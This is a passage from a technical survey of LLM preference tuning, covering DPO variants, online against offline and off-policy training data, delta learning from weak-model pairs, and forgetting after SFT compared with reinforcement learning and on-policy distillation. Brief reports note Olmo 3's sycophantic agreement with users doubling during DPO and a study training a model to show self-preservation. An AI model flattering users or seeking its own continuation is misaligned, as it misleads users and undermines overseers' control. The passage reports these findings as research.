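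Other researchers have changed the optimiser or the objective. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) focuses on how strongly DPO depends on the SFT model it starts from, and nests one optimisation problem inside another to stabilise training. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL divergence used to derive DPO's loss with divergences that resist displacement. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces squeezing to directions in which the loss curves sharply, where the downward push makes errors grow fastest. It uses an optimiser that favours flatter regions, which its theory predicts will weaken squeezing.

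Another option is to change the data instead of the loss. Filtering by CHES score removes pairs whose responses are too similar for the model to separate safely. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) argues that these pairs still contain useful information. It uses them as comparisons to guide the search for better weights, instead of training directly on the gap between the two responses.

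These methods don't measure which responses have gained probability, but sampling from the model during training does. HyPO, the hybrid method from Song and colleagues, uses such samples to penalise movement away from the reference model. When they tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback, DPO lowered its MT-Bench score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO kept it at 8.09. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model and corrects for length, the win rate rose from 26.0% to 28.4% with DPO and to 30.7% with HyPO. The penalty applies to both good and bad changes, so it would also limit the benign displacement in Example 6.1.

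## Online against offline training: the experiments

HyPO outperformed DPO on the same preference labels by also sampling responses from the model during training. Many other experiments compare online and offline training, mostly on summaries, chat and mathematics. They are relevant to the claim that pretrained features let a model apply what it learns from other writers' text to its own. But most of them vary how often the data change during training, and only a few vary who wrote the responses.

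### One loss and one set of preferences

Tang and colleagues ran the most systematic early comparison in 2024. They used the same loss online and offline, identity preference optimization (IPO), which is a close relative of DPO. With $\rho(y)$ again standing for the ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability under the SFT model, IPO minimises

$$\big(\log\rho(y^+)-\log\rho(y^-)-m\big)^2.$$

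The DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the two logarithms widens. The IPO loss is lowest when the gap equals a fixed value $m$, which is smaller when the regularisation is stronger.

The researchers trained a "golden" preference model with 11 billion parameters on human comparisons so that they could get as many judgments as they liked without human raters. They used it to relabel the pairs in each dataset. In the offline runs, they trained the policy directly on these pairs. In the online runs, they used the pairs to train a smaller "proxy" preference model, which then judged new responses from the current policy. The golden model compared the resulting policies with a fixed baseline on 2,048 prompts. In the main experiments, the policy and the proxy each had 770 million parameters.

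Both kinds of training helped at first and then did harm as the policy moved further from the SFT model. At the same KL divergence, online training generally had the higher win rate. Its best result was also higher on all four datasets. The gap was wide for summarization and helpfulness, and narrower for harmlessness and for conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models. Poor tuning of the offline method probably doesn't explain the gap, because Tang and colleagues tried several learning rates, regularisation strengths and training lengths for offline training but only one configuration for online training.

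However, the policy had first gone through SFT on all the responses in the pairs, both preferred and dispreferred, so the fixed dataset was close to on-policy when preference training began. The gap mostly measures the performance lost by keeping the data fixed while the model changes, and is weaker evidence about the effect of training on responses from unfamiliar writers.

### Testing explanations for the gap

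Online training may do better because it covers a wider range of responses. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run and used them to train a new policy offline. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, apart from small numerical differences. Training on the same pairs in random order was little better than ordinary offline training on three of the four datasets. On the fourth, Chatbot Arena, the results were close to those of online training. Light shuffling did no meaningful harm, and performance fell sharply only when the pairs were thoroughly shuffled.

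Another possibility is that the original responses were too poor. The researchers replaced both responses in each pair with ones from the final online policy, which had a very high win rate, and the golden model labelled them. Offline training on these pairs improved only slightly on the SFT model. This is the study's closest test of learning from another writer's text, and it counts against the claim that lessons carry over easily, because the starting model learned little from responses much better than its own.

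The researchers also considered whether offline policies were worse at telling good responses from bad. A policy trained with IPO can act as a classifier by choosing the response whose probability has risen more relative to the SFT model. Offline policies reached an accuracy of about 70% on the training pairs, compared with 70% to 90% for the proxy preference models. But learning to rank others' responses evidently did not translate directly into writing good ones. More accurate offline policies didn't have higher win rates, and the online policies wrote better responses despite an accuracy of about 50% or less on the fixed pairs.

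Finally, Tang and colleagues asked whether the downward push on dispreferred responses was responsible for the gap between online and offline training. They replaced IPO with Best-of-2, which is SFT on the better response in each pair and doesn't push the other response down. Online training still did better on two of the three datasets they report. However, offline training on the shuffled online data now roughly matched online training, so the order of the data mattered much less than it had with IPO.

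### Whether larger models close the gap

If broad pretraining makes off-policy problems harmless, the gap between online and offline training should shrink as models improve. Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison with policies of 3 billion and 11 billion parameters, keeping the same proxy preference model. For each size, they divided the 90th percentile of each method's results by the online figure.

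On two of three datasets, larger policies trained on the shuffled online data came much closer to the online result, so the order of the data mattered less as size increased. The gap between online training and ordinary offline training also narrowed, but far more slowly, and the researchers could not tell whether it would eventually close or level off. The original dataset was therefore still not an adequate substitute for fresh responses, even for larger policies. On the third dataset, Chatbot Arena, there was no clear trend.

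The researchers acknowledge that they used only open-source datasets in a controlled setting and did not test state-of-the-art models. They also reduced the batch size and the number of training steps for the larger policies to save computing power. The largest policy is small by current standards, and the experiment varied the number of parameters, not the breadth of pretraining. A 14-fold increase in size did not remove the problem, but we can't infer from this how much of it remains in the much larger models of 2026.

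### When fresh responses matter

Tajwar and colleagues built tasks that let them control how likely the best responses were under the reference model. In one, the best response was the shortest possible one, which the reference model rarely wrote. In another, the best response was about 203 tokens long, the average length in the dataset. They trained with PPO, always using 64 responses per update but generating up to 256 at a time. With the larger batches, later updates used responses from an older version of the model.

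When the goal was to write short responses, fresher data led to shorter responses after the same number of updates, but freshness made almost no difference when the goal was average length. Fresh data helped most when the researchers also truncated 95% of the responses in the preference dataset, so that the data overlapped little with the reference model's responses.

Stale data should therefore do less harm where broad pretraining has already made the best responses likely. In ordinary preference tuning, though, the best responses are often not already likely, because raters tend to favour much longer responses than the reference model usually gives. In a more realistic test with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and a simulated human rater, fresher data again produced higher rewards.

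The algorithm matters too. PPO performed about as well with eight updates on each batch as with one, probably because of its clipping. Sampling responses from the current model also worked well in combination with lowering the probability of bad ones. On the tasks where the best responses were initially unlikely, DPO on pairs sampled from the current model outperformed both offline DPO and PPO.

### How often to refresh the data

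Generating new responses before every update takes a lot of compute, so a developer might want to know how rarely it can be done without losing the benefit. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. A copy of the model wrote the responses, and the researchers varied how many updates they made before replacing that copy with the current model. They trained separate models for mathematics, where a program checked the answers, and for chat, where a reward model scored the responses.

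The table shows percentage accuracy on two mathematics tests and scores on two chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval (judged by GPT-4 Turbo) and Arena-Hard (judged by GPT-4o). Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each response with other responses to the same prompt.

| Training | Updates between refreshes | MATH-500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
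|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | never refreshed | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | – | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

In mathematics, refreshing every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing every update. For chat, refreshing every 100 updates was too unstable with the settings the researchers used. Refreshing every 10 updates gave nearly all of online DPO's advantage on AlpacaEval but only about 40% of it on Arena-Hard, while refreshing every 5 gave most of it on both.

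The model's own starting version wrote the offline responses, so the gap is due to stale data rather than to data from a different model. In mathematics, fresh responses also add new information, unlike in Tang and colleagues' setup, because the program checks each one against the correct answer. Lanchantin and colleagues tested only one starting model, and the chat reward model favoured long answers, which they tried to offset by correcting for length when choosing checkpoints. Still, the gaps are large, and they appear in a model with far broader pretraining than the models Tang and colleagues used.

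### When other models' answers work better

*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* varies the source of the responses used in DPO. It trains each of five models for two rounds, with every possible order of on-policy and off-policy pairs. The off-policy responses come from UltraFeedback, and the on-policy responses come from the model as it is at the start of the round. The same preference model labels both. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

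| Model | Start | Off, then off | Off, then on | On, then off | On, then on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6% | 27.8% | 40.6% | 36.4% | 44.5% |
| Zephyr-7B (after SFT only) | 8.1% | 23.8% | 33.3% | 22.2% | 19.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.4% | 9.3% | 7.7% | 7.1% | 5.8% |
| Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters) | 5.8% | 6.4% | 4.9% | 5.7% | 5.6% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1.8% | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.8% | 2.2% |

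Llama-3 did best with on-policy pairs in both rounds. Zephyr did best with off-policy pairs in the first round and on-policy pairs in the second. For the three weakest models, off-policy pairs were better in every comparison, although the differences for Phi-2 and Pythia are small.

The paper's explanation is that preference training has two stages. A model first needs varied examples to learn what the raters prefer, and later needs high-quality ones. To separate the effects of variety and quality from the effect of which model wrote the responses, the researchers also trained Zephyr on responses by Llama-3, which were better than UltraFeedback's on average but less varied. In the first round, these raised Zephyr's win rate by 5.4 percentage points, about as much as its own responses did and far less than UltraFeedback's 12.7. In a second round, after one on UltraFeedback, the gains were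 8.6 points from Llama-3's responses, 12.5 from Zephyr's own and only 3.0 from more UltraFeedback. When the win rate wasn't corrected for length, however, Zephyr's own responses had no advantage over Llama-3's, so it isn't clear how much it mattered which model wrote them.

The paper also proposes a test to decide which data to use. A preference model compares the model's own responses with those in the dataset, and the developer trains on whichever source wins more often. The test picked the more effective data in 14 of the 15 cases with DPO. The exception was Zephyr after a round of training on its own responses, where the test selected on-policy data but off-policy data helped more. Much of the pattern may therefore depend on which source has the better answers, although Llama-3's weak effect on Zephyr in the first round shows that quality isn't the only factor.

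These results can be reconciled with Tajwar and colleagues' finding that on-policy sampling matters most when good responses are unlikely. The stale responses in their PPO experiments were no better than fresh ones, because they came from older copies of the same model. UltraFeedback, by contrast, contains answers that a weak model would hardly ever write, so fresh samples can't replace them. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, similarly describes online preference training as mostly reshaping what a model can already produce.

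### Making off-policy pairs count less

Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *WPO*, tried to get some of the benefit of on-policy data without generating any responses. Their method, weighted preference optimization, multiplies the DPO loss for each pair by the weights of its two responses. The weight of a response $y$ with $|y|$ tokens is

$$w(x,y)=\exp\left(\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t|x,y_{<t})}{\sum_v\pi_\theta(v|x,y_{<t})^2}\right).$$

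The numerator is the probability of the token that appears in the response. The denominator is the average probability of a token sampled from the model at that point, where $v$ runs over the whole vocabulary. Responses the model might have written have weights near 1, and less likely ones have lower weights. If every token in a response has a probability of 0.4 where the model's own samples would average 0.8, the weight is 0.5. A pair of such responses counts for a quarter as much as an on-policy pair.

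On UltraFeedback, this weighting raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate from 20.6% with DPO to 24.4% for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, and from 28.2% to 33.8% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Most of the benefit came from the weight on the dispreferred response. Using only that weight worked about as well as using both, while using only the weight on the preferred response was usually worse than plain DPO. This fits the squeezing effect, in which lowering the probability of an already improbable response also lowers the probability of other reasonable responses.

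However, Llama-3's average score on six standard tests of knowledge and reasoning was lower after WPO (70.2%) than after DPO (71.6%). Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that weighting doesn't fully close the gap with on-policy training.

Mixing sources helped more than weighting did. When each prompt had five responses from the model itself and one from GPT-4 Turbo, plain DPO reached 37.9% for Mistral and 44.2% for Llama-3. With WPO, the mixture also beat purely on-policy data for both models. Off-policy data alone was slightly better than on-policy data for Mistral and worse for Llama-3. Some of the mixture's advantage may be specific to AlpacaEval, because GPT-4 Turbo wrote some of the training responses, scored all of them, and wrote the benchmark's comparison answers.

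### Learning from the difference between two weak answers

The best evidence that a model can learn from responses it didn't write comes from preference pairs in which neither response is worth imitating. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) begins with a toy example. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct used an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. SFT on answers with three headings reduced this to 4.4, but DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two increased it to 81.1, as the model turned almost every word into a heading. When both answers had three headings, DPO left the average almost unchanged. The model had learned from the difference between the answers to use more headings, and it used far more than either answer contained.

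The same thing happened with general ability, though the effect was much smaller. Geng and colleagues filtered UltraFeedback to keep only responses by models weaker than the ones they were training. SFT on the preferred responses lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, whereas DPO on the preference pairs raised it from 63.9 to 64.5.

They then tried to replace the preference data for Tülu 3, an open model with a published training recipe. The original data used responses from models with up to 72 billion parameters, and GPT-4o chose between them for about $10,000. The replacement used no judge: the preferred response always came from a Qwen 2.5 model with 3 billion parameters, and the rejected one from a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion. Both runs started from the same SFT model, which averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks. Training on the original data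 raised the average to 63.0, and training on the replacement raised it to 63.4. When the preferred responses came from the 1.5-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from a 0.5-billion-parameter model, the average still rose to 59.3, although the 1.5-billion-parameter model itself averaged only 45.8.

A simplified mathematical model shows why this can work. Geng and colleagues represent the student, the two teachers and the truth as directions in a high-dimensional space. A model's accuracy depends on the cosine of its angle with the truth, written $\alpha_0$ for the student, $\alpha_c$ for the better teacher and $\alpha_r$ for the worse one. Training to prefer the better teacher's labels moves the student along the difference between the teachers. The useful part of this movement is proportional to

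$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2).$$

With $\alpha_0=0.8$, $\alpha_c=0.6$ and $\alpha_r=0.4$, this is $0.2\times0.36=0.072$, which is positive even though both teachers are worse than the student. Errors that the teachers share cancel out. Their other errors can still do damage if they align with the student's errors, but in high dimensions the two are usually nearly perpendicular. The result also requires training to stop before the student picks up too many of the teachers' remaining errors, and it applies to a simple classifier, not a language model.

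### Which off-policy pairs work

Open training recipes have since adopted this idea on a larger scale. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an open family of models whose preference data include pairs with one answer from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and one from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The developers first tried rewriting the responses in their older data with better models, but this brought no gain, probably because both responses in each pair were now good. Pairs with a wider quality gap worked better. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) extends the finding to reasoning tasks and attributes gains outside the training domain to wider quality gaps within pairs.

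Successful off-policy pairs thus most obviously share a clear difference in quality between their two responses. Geng and colleagues tested all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models and had GPT-4o rate the responses from 1 to 5. Results improved until the average gap in ratings reached about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The preferred response also has to be reasonably good compared with the model in training, but improving it beyond roughly that model's own level made little difference.

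A quality gap between the preferred and rejected responses is not always enough. Training an 8-billion-parameter student to prefer responses from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model over those from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter versions made the student worse, and the probabilities of both responses fell during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that the student learned to avoid good behaviour, because even the rejected responses were much better than its own. Tang and colleagues similarly found that pairing responses from an early and a late online policy didn't help much, despite the contrast between them. Pairs in which the SFT model generated at least one response worked better.

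Variety in the preference data seems to matter too, at least for small models. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a mixed preference dataset raised the average score of Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct by 3.2 percentage points, while pairs from Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 0.6 billion parameters raised it by only 0.2. Using a 32-billion-parameter model for the preferred answers gave the same gain as the 4-billion-parameter model.

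Training can also fail for reasons unrelated to who wrote the data. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model that became less accurate after DPO on Olmo 3's pairs. The mechanism that spreads work evenly across the model's subnetworks seems to have caused the drop. Training changed the top-ranked subnetwork for 54% of tokens with the mechanism on, compared with 5% with it off. With it off, DPO also improved the model's answers while preserving its reasoning.

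These experiments mostly compare off-policy datasets with each other, so none of them shows that off-policy pairs are as good as fresh on-policy ones. Their success is also hard to reconcile with the evidence from WPO that dispreferred responses should be on-policy, since the rejected answers came from much weaker models. A wide quality gap may outweigh the side effects of off-policy data, or the tests may measure different things, since Geng and colleagues mostly used tests with correct answers, while Zhou and colleagues relied on a judge's opinion of chat responses. A model can also learn any other trait that distinguishes the preferred answers from the rejected ones. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) finds that Olmo 3's tendency to agree with users more than doubled during DPO.

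### Why a reward model can help without new information

It is puzzling that online training has an advantage even when its reward model adds no fresh human judgement. Suppose the reward model and the policy can represent exactly the same preferences, and each stage of training finds the true optimum. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* proves that online and offline training then lead to the same policy, whatever responses the dataset covers.

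In practice, online training did better than offline training when both used the DPO loss to train Pythia models to summarize posts. For online training, the starting model wrote 25 summaries per post, a reward model ranked them, and the best and worst formed a pair. With 1.4 billion parameters, the model's win rate against human summaries was 49.7% after offline DPO and 52.2% after a second pass through the data. A round of online training raised the win rate to 56.1% when it started from the SFT model and 59.3% when it started from the offline DPO model.

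The proposed explanation is that judging a summary is easier than writing one. Judging might require only a fairly simple rule, and neural networks tend to learn simple rules from fewer examples. The reward model can therefore come close to the right rule with limited data. Reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that do well by some simple rule, while offline training searches among all the policies that fit the pairs.

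Two kinds of evidence support this. When the reward model chose the best of several summaries, making it larger than 1.4 billion parameters brought no clear benefit, even for a policy with 6.9 billion, whereas making the policy larger helped. The researchers also predicted that the online advantage would vanish where judging is no easier than writing. For two-word summaries, online training raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. It also did not help when the reward was the overlap with a hidden reference summary, since a judge would need to know the reference and could then copy it.

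Both results have other possible explanations. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than full-length ones, so a dataset covers them better, and coverage theory would also predict a smaller gap. In the other test, the reward model had no access to the hidden summaries, so it may have labelled new responses badly. All the experiments involve summaries and small models. Each online run used a single round of responses from its starting model, so the comparison doesn't test continuous refreshing. The pairs of best and worst summaries also probably had more contrast than the original pairs, although the same selection method brought almost no benefit for two-word summaries.

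The argument also depends on the judge staying reliable as the policy changes. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the proxy was more accurate than the policies, but its accuracy declined as the online policy moved away from the original data. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) uses a weak language model as the judge and finds it highly effective for labelling a fixed dataset, but the method may do worse in online DPO unless developers keep updating the judge.

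### Reconciling the experiments with coverage theory

According to the coverage theorems, offline training fails because responses are missing from the dataset. Tang and colleagues gave the offline learner every response from a successful online run, but most of the gap between offline and online training remained. This is strong evidence against coverage being the whole explanation.

The two are compatible, however, because the theorems mostly describe the policy that best fits the data, which doesn't depend on the order of examples. Real training updates the model in small steps, so order can matter. With shuffled data, the model trains early on responses from late online policies, which it would rarely generate, and trains late on responses from early policies it has since moved away from. Many dispreferred responses are therefore already improbable when training lowers their probability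 further, and the squeezing effect is strongest for such responses.

This would explain why the shuffled data matched online training under Best-of-2, which has no downward push, and why WPO's gains come mainly from giving less weight to unlikely dispreferred responses. Tang and colleagues did not test this explanation directly. One test would be to apply WPO's weights to the shuffled data and see whether the gap under IPO disappears.

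The saved responses also cover only what the online policy produced during its training, and the offline policy can drift toward other responses. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* doesn't predict this result either way, because its lower bound applies only to data from the starting model, and most of the shuffled data came from later, better policies.

Coverage seems to explain more of the gap between online and offline training as models grow, since larger policies trained on the shuffled data came closer to the online result. For large models, a fixed dataset with the right responses might be nearly enough to match online training. But as Tang and colleagues point out, their shuffled dataset came from a sequence of improving policies, and a developer would have to run online training first to collect one like it.

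## What training on another model's text does to existing abilities

Most of the experiments so far measured how well a model learned what its developers wanted to teach it, but training can also damage abilities unrelated to the training data. If fine-tuning changes a good model only a little, this damage should be small. DPO's large KL divergences on TL;DR suggest the change isn't always small, but a model could change how it writes summaries without getting worse at mathematics. Researchers can test for damage by training a model on one task and measuring its performance on others. They have mostly done this with SFT, so the results apply only partly to preference pairs.

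### Chat training that hurts mathematics

In May 2026, researchers trained several student models on answers that other models, the teachers, gave to prompts from Alpaca, a set of general chat prompts. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The students kept most of their ability on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. But some did much worse on MATH-500 and on olympiad problems, with larger drops on harder problems. The size of the drop varied widely between pairs of student and teacher. Each test had only 200 problems, so a gap of a few percentage points could be due to chance.

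Removing the few simple mathematics problems from Alpaca made no difference. The damage seems to affect reasoning more than stored knowledge, since an MMLU answer takes a single token while an olympiad problem takes a long chain of reasoning. The researchers tested four explanations.

Students may become weaker partly because they imitate weaker teachers. But Qwen students also got worse after training on answers by Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which are much stronger. A regression predicted a substantial loss even when student and teacher were equally good.

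Another possible explanation was that fitting high-perplexity text pushes the weights in erratic directions. Perplexity correlated only weakly with the damage, and lists of three-digit numbers had higher perplexity than chat answers but did much less harm. However, perplexity may be a poor measure of how unfamiliar a text is to the student. Nearly random numbers are hard to predict even for the model that generated them, so a student can assign them low probability without differing much from the teacher. Comparing the two models' probabilities, as the coverage profile does, would be a better test.

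Training might also simply add noise to the weights. To check, the researchers mixed the student's own answers, labelled "mode A", with the teacher's, labelled "mode B". Noise should hurt performance in both modes, but performance fell only in mode B. When they trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, two Qwen students showed the same pattern, but Llama-70B got worse in both modes.

The explanation they favoured was that the student adopts a reasoning style it can't use well. Qwen models usually lay out mathematics with LaTeX and markdown, for example, and they stopped doing so after training on answers by Llama-8B. Several results support this explanation, though the researchers considered each one weak on its own:

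- A small number of chat answers that the student had written before the training restored most of its lost ability.
- Starting a response with text from the original student also helped.
- Qwen3 models that trained with their reasoning mode off, and took the tests with it on, lost less.
- Showing the student examples of the teacher's answers during training, and removing them afterwards, prevented the damage in some students but not in others.

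A few chat answers can't have retaught the model olympiad mathematics, so most of the ability must have survived. The recovery doesn't prove that style caused the loss, because the same answers could have reversed other changes. Some of the loss may also go beyond style, since the gap between the damaged and original models narrowed but didn't close with up to 64 attempts per olympiad problem.

The researchers also had student models write answers under a prompt to talk like a pirate, then trained them on those answers without the prompt. These data were off-policy but not off-model, and they did little or no harm except on IFEval, which penalises the pirate style directly. An unusual voice is therefore not enough to cause the damage. If style explains the damage, the order and kind of reasoning steps must be what matters, and a pirate version of Qwen presumably keeps those.

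### Correct answers can still do harm

*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) more closely isolates the effect of which model writes the training text. The student, Qwen3.5-4B, was trained to show either concern for animal welfare or self-preservation. GPT-4.1 wrote the initial responses, and then either GPT-4.1 or the student rewrote them. Training on the student's own rewrites preserved more of its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, than training on GPT-4.1's. Rewrites by Sonnet-5 lowered the score, while those by Qwen3.6-27B, a larger relative of the student, preserved it about as well as the student's own. The rewriting model's similarity to the student therefore seems to matter more than its strength. But the student's rewrites also produced weaker traits than GPT-4.1's, so the student may have kept some of its ability only because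 it learned less.

Adding more correct text from other models can make a model worse even at the tasks in the data. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on a dataset of reasoning problems, and it averaged 36.8 on coding and mathematics tests. When they used three times as many responses per problem, chosen at random from several models' correct answers, it averaged 31.7. When they kept the original number of responses but chose those most probable under Llama-3.1-8B, it averaged 41.5.

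*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why training on correct answers can cause forgetting. In a simple linear classifier, SFT fits the style of the demonstrations as well as their meaning, and fitting the style can shift the boundary between meanings the classifier had already learned. Reinforcement learning avoids this in the same classifier because it treats all correct answers alike. The classifier outputs only one token, so the result is at most an analogy for long reasoning.

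### Why on-policy updates stay close to the starting model

Suppose a model answers a question correctly in style A 30% of the time, correctly in style B 10% of the time, and wrongly otherwise. An idealised form of reinforcement learning samples many answers, keeps the correct ones and fits the model to them. The model then uses style A 75% of the time and style B 25%. Of all the policies that are always correct, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the starting model, at 0.92 nats. SFT on a dataset written entirely in style B would give a divergence of 2.3 nats. If the dataset used a style that the starting model used only 0.1% of the time, the divergence would be 6.9 nats.

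Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) proved in *RL's Razor* that policy gradient methods converge to this closest solution under certain conditions, even without a KL penalty. The proof assumes a mathematically convenient family of policies that neural networks don't generally form, so real training may match the result only roughly.

They then compared SFT with GRPO by training Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, with dozens of settings for each method. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the SFT answers for mathematics, and GPT-4o wrote those for chemistry. GRPO improved accuracy on the new tasks while hardly changing scores on six unrelated benchmarks, but SFT lowered those scores, most sharply after mathematics training. The SFT runs on chemistry showed the same trade-off between learning the new task and keeping existing abilities when repeated on models with 7 billion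 and 14 billion parameters, which is evidence against larger models being immune.

To find out what predicts forgetting, they trained a small network to respond to a handwritten digit with any digit of the same parity (even or odd). They then measured how much the network had forgotten about classifying clothes, which it had also learned. The KL divergence from the starting network, measured on the digit task, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across training methods. Measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34% to 58%, so a small change in weights does not guarantee that abilities will survive. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71% of the variation.

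SFT caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when its labels came from the distribution closest to the starting network's own among those that are always correct. SFT on answers from a network already trained with reinforcement learning did about as well as reinforcement learning. Off-policy data can therefore be safe if it is close to what the model would have written.

Distance doesn't fully explain the loss, though. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) compares SFT with on-policy distillation in a small experiment. Both methods moved the model's outputs almost exactly the same distance, by a different measure, but the model retained 83% of its earlier performance after SFT and 95% after distillation.

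### How fresh the data must be

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, MMLU questions and Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. Llama-3.1-8B gained 25.5 percentage points on Countdown after SFT on answers by Llama-3.3-70B, but lost 36.4 points on other tasks. With GRPO, it gained 60.4 points and lost nothing. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference in most settings. Simple REINFORCE learned less than GRPO but forgot little in most settings, which suggests that GRPO forgets less than SFT mainly because it uses on-policy data.

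Their theoretical explanation depends on the shape of the starting policy. In a simulation where the policy had two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one that could move to the new task, the on-policy method shifted the second and left the first mostly intact. SFT stretched the second and then moved probability out of the first to cover the new task. When the starting policy was a single bell curve, SFT forgot less, as the training objectives would suggest. SFT minimises a KL divergence averaged over the target data, which should encourage the model to keep some probability everywhere, while reinforcement learning minimises one averaged over the model's own responses, which should encourage it to concentrate on a few. A broadly pretrained model is more like the two-curve policy, so breadth may increase the advantage of on-policy data instead of making the data's source irrelevant. On-policy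 training also began to forget when the new task was far enough away.

Chen and colleagues next tested whether SFT on a model's own responses would give the same protection. Correct answers that the model had written before training were not enough. When the training task was MMLU, they lowered the 1-billion-parameter Llama's average on other tasks by 34.6 points, compared with 28.9 points for Llama-3.3-70B's answers. Generating new answers at the start of each of the two passes through the data reduced forgetting to little or none, and the model learned the task at least about as well as it did from the larger model's answers. The data therefore don't have to be fresh at every update, though one refresh might not be enough for longer training.

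These results also weaken the evidence linking KL divergence to forgetting. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 across the small models, methods and tasks, so KL divergence accounts for only about 27% of the variation in forgetting. On MMLU, training the small Llama on its own old answers led to less KL divergence than training it on the larger model's answers, but more forgetting.

### On-policy distillation

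Reinforcement learning gives one reward for a whole response, which makes it slow. On-policy distillation keeps the student's own responses but scores every token. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 post from an AI company, describes the process:

1. The student writes a response to a prompt.
2. The teacher computes the probability it would have given each token in that response, which takes one pass through the teacher's network.
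3. Each token's reward is the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the student's.
4. A reinforcement learning update makes tokens with positive rewards more likely and tokens with negative rewards less likely.

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher would have given it 0.05, the reward is −2.3. If the student gave it 0.2 and the teacher 0.6, the reward is +1.1. Each token's reward excludes the rewards of later tokens. Averaged over the student's responses, this reward is minus the KL divergence of the student from the teacher.

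In one example, a student model treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic. The teacher model gave low scores to the tokens that began the wrong approach, but it didn't penalise the wrong final answer, because that followed predictably from the earlier reasoning.

On-policy distillation can also repair lost abilities. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B on the company's internal documents, which raised its accuracy on questions about them from 18% to 43% but cut its score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, from 85% to 45%. When chat answers written by Qwen3-8B replaced 30% of the training data, the model scored 36% on the document questions and 79% on IFEval. On-policy distillation with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher then raised these scores to 41% and 83%. In the mixed training data, chat answers from the larger Qwen3-32B preserved instruction following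 less well than Qwen3-8B's own answers.

The company also trained Qwen3-32B by SFT on a fixed set of its own outputs. Every usable learning rate lowered the IFEval score, although in theory the training should change nothing, since the average gradient on a model's own samples is zero. The proposed explanation is that a finite batch never matches the model's distribution exactly, so the first update moves the model slightly, and the fixed data become more off-policy as training proceeds. This can't be the full explanation, because samples from the original model should on average pull the changed model back towards the original. The limited size of the dataset and the noise in each update probably also contribute. The result fits the finding that answers a model generated before training don't prevent forgetting.

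On-policy distillation can only train on responses the student can produce, so Thinking Machines first used SFT to teach unfamiliar material. This is another case where off-policy text supplies responses the model can't produce on its own.

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) removes the need for a separate teacher. The student writes a response, and a copy of the same model with a correct demonstration in its prompt scores the tokens. When a reasoning model had to learn from short answers with no reasoning, SFT shortened its responses and cut its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%, while self-distillation avoided this decline.

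### Smaller updates remove much of the damage

The results of SFT depend heavily on the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) reran four of the comparisons from *Retaining by Doing* with the same training data, but also tried lower learning rates and smaller batches. Each table cell gives the change on the new task, then the average change on other tasks, in percentage points.

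| Model and new task | SFT, earlier settings | SFT, lower rate and smaller batches | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | +9.3, −33.0 | +12.1, +0.6 | +12.0, −1.2 |
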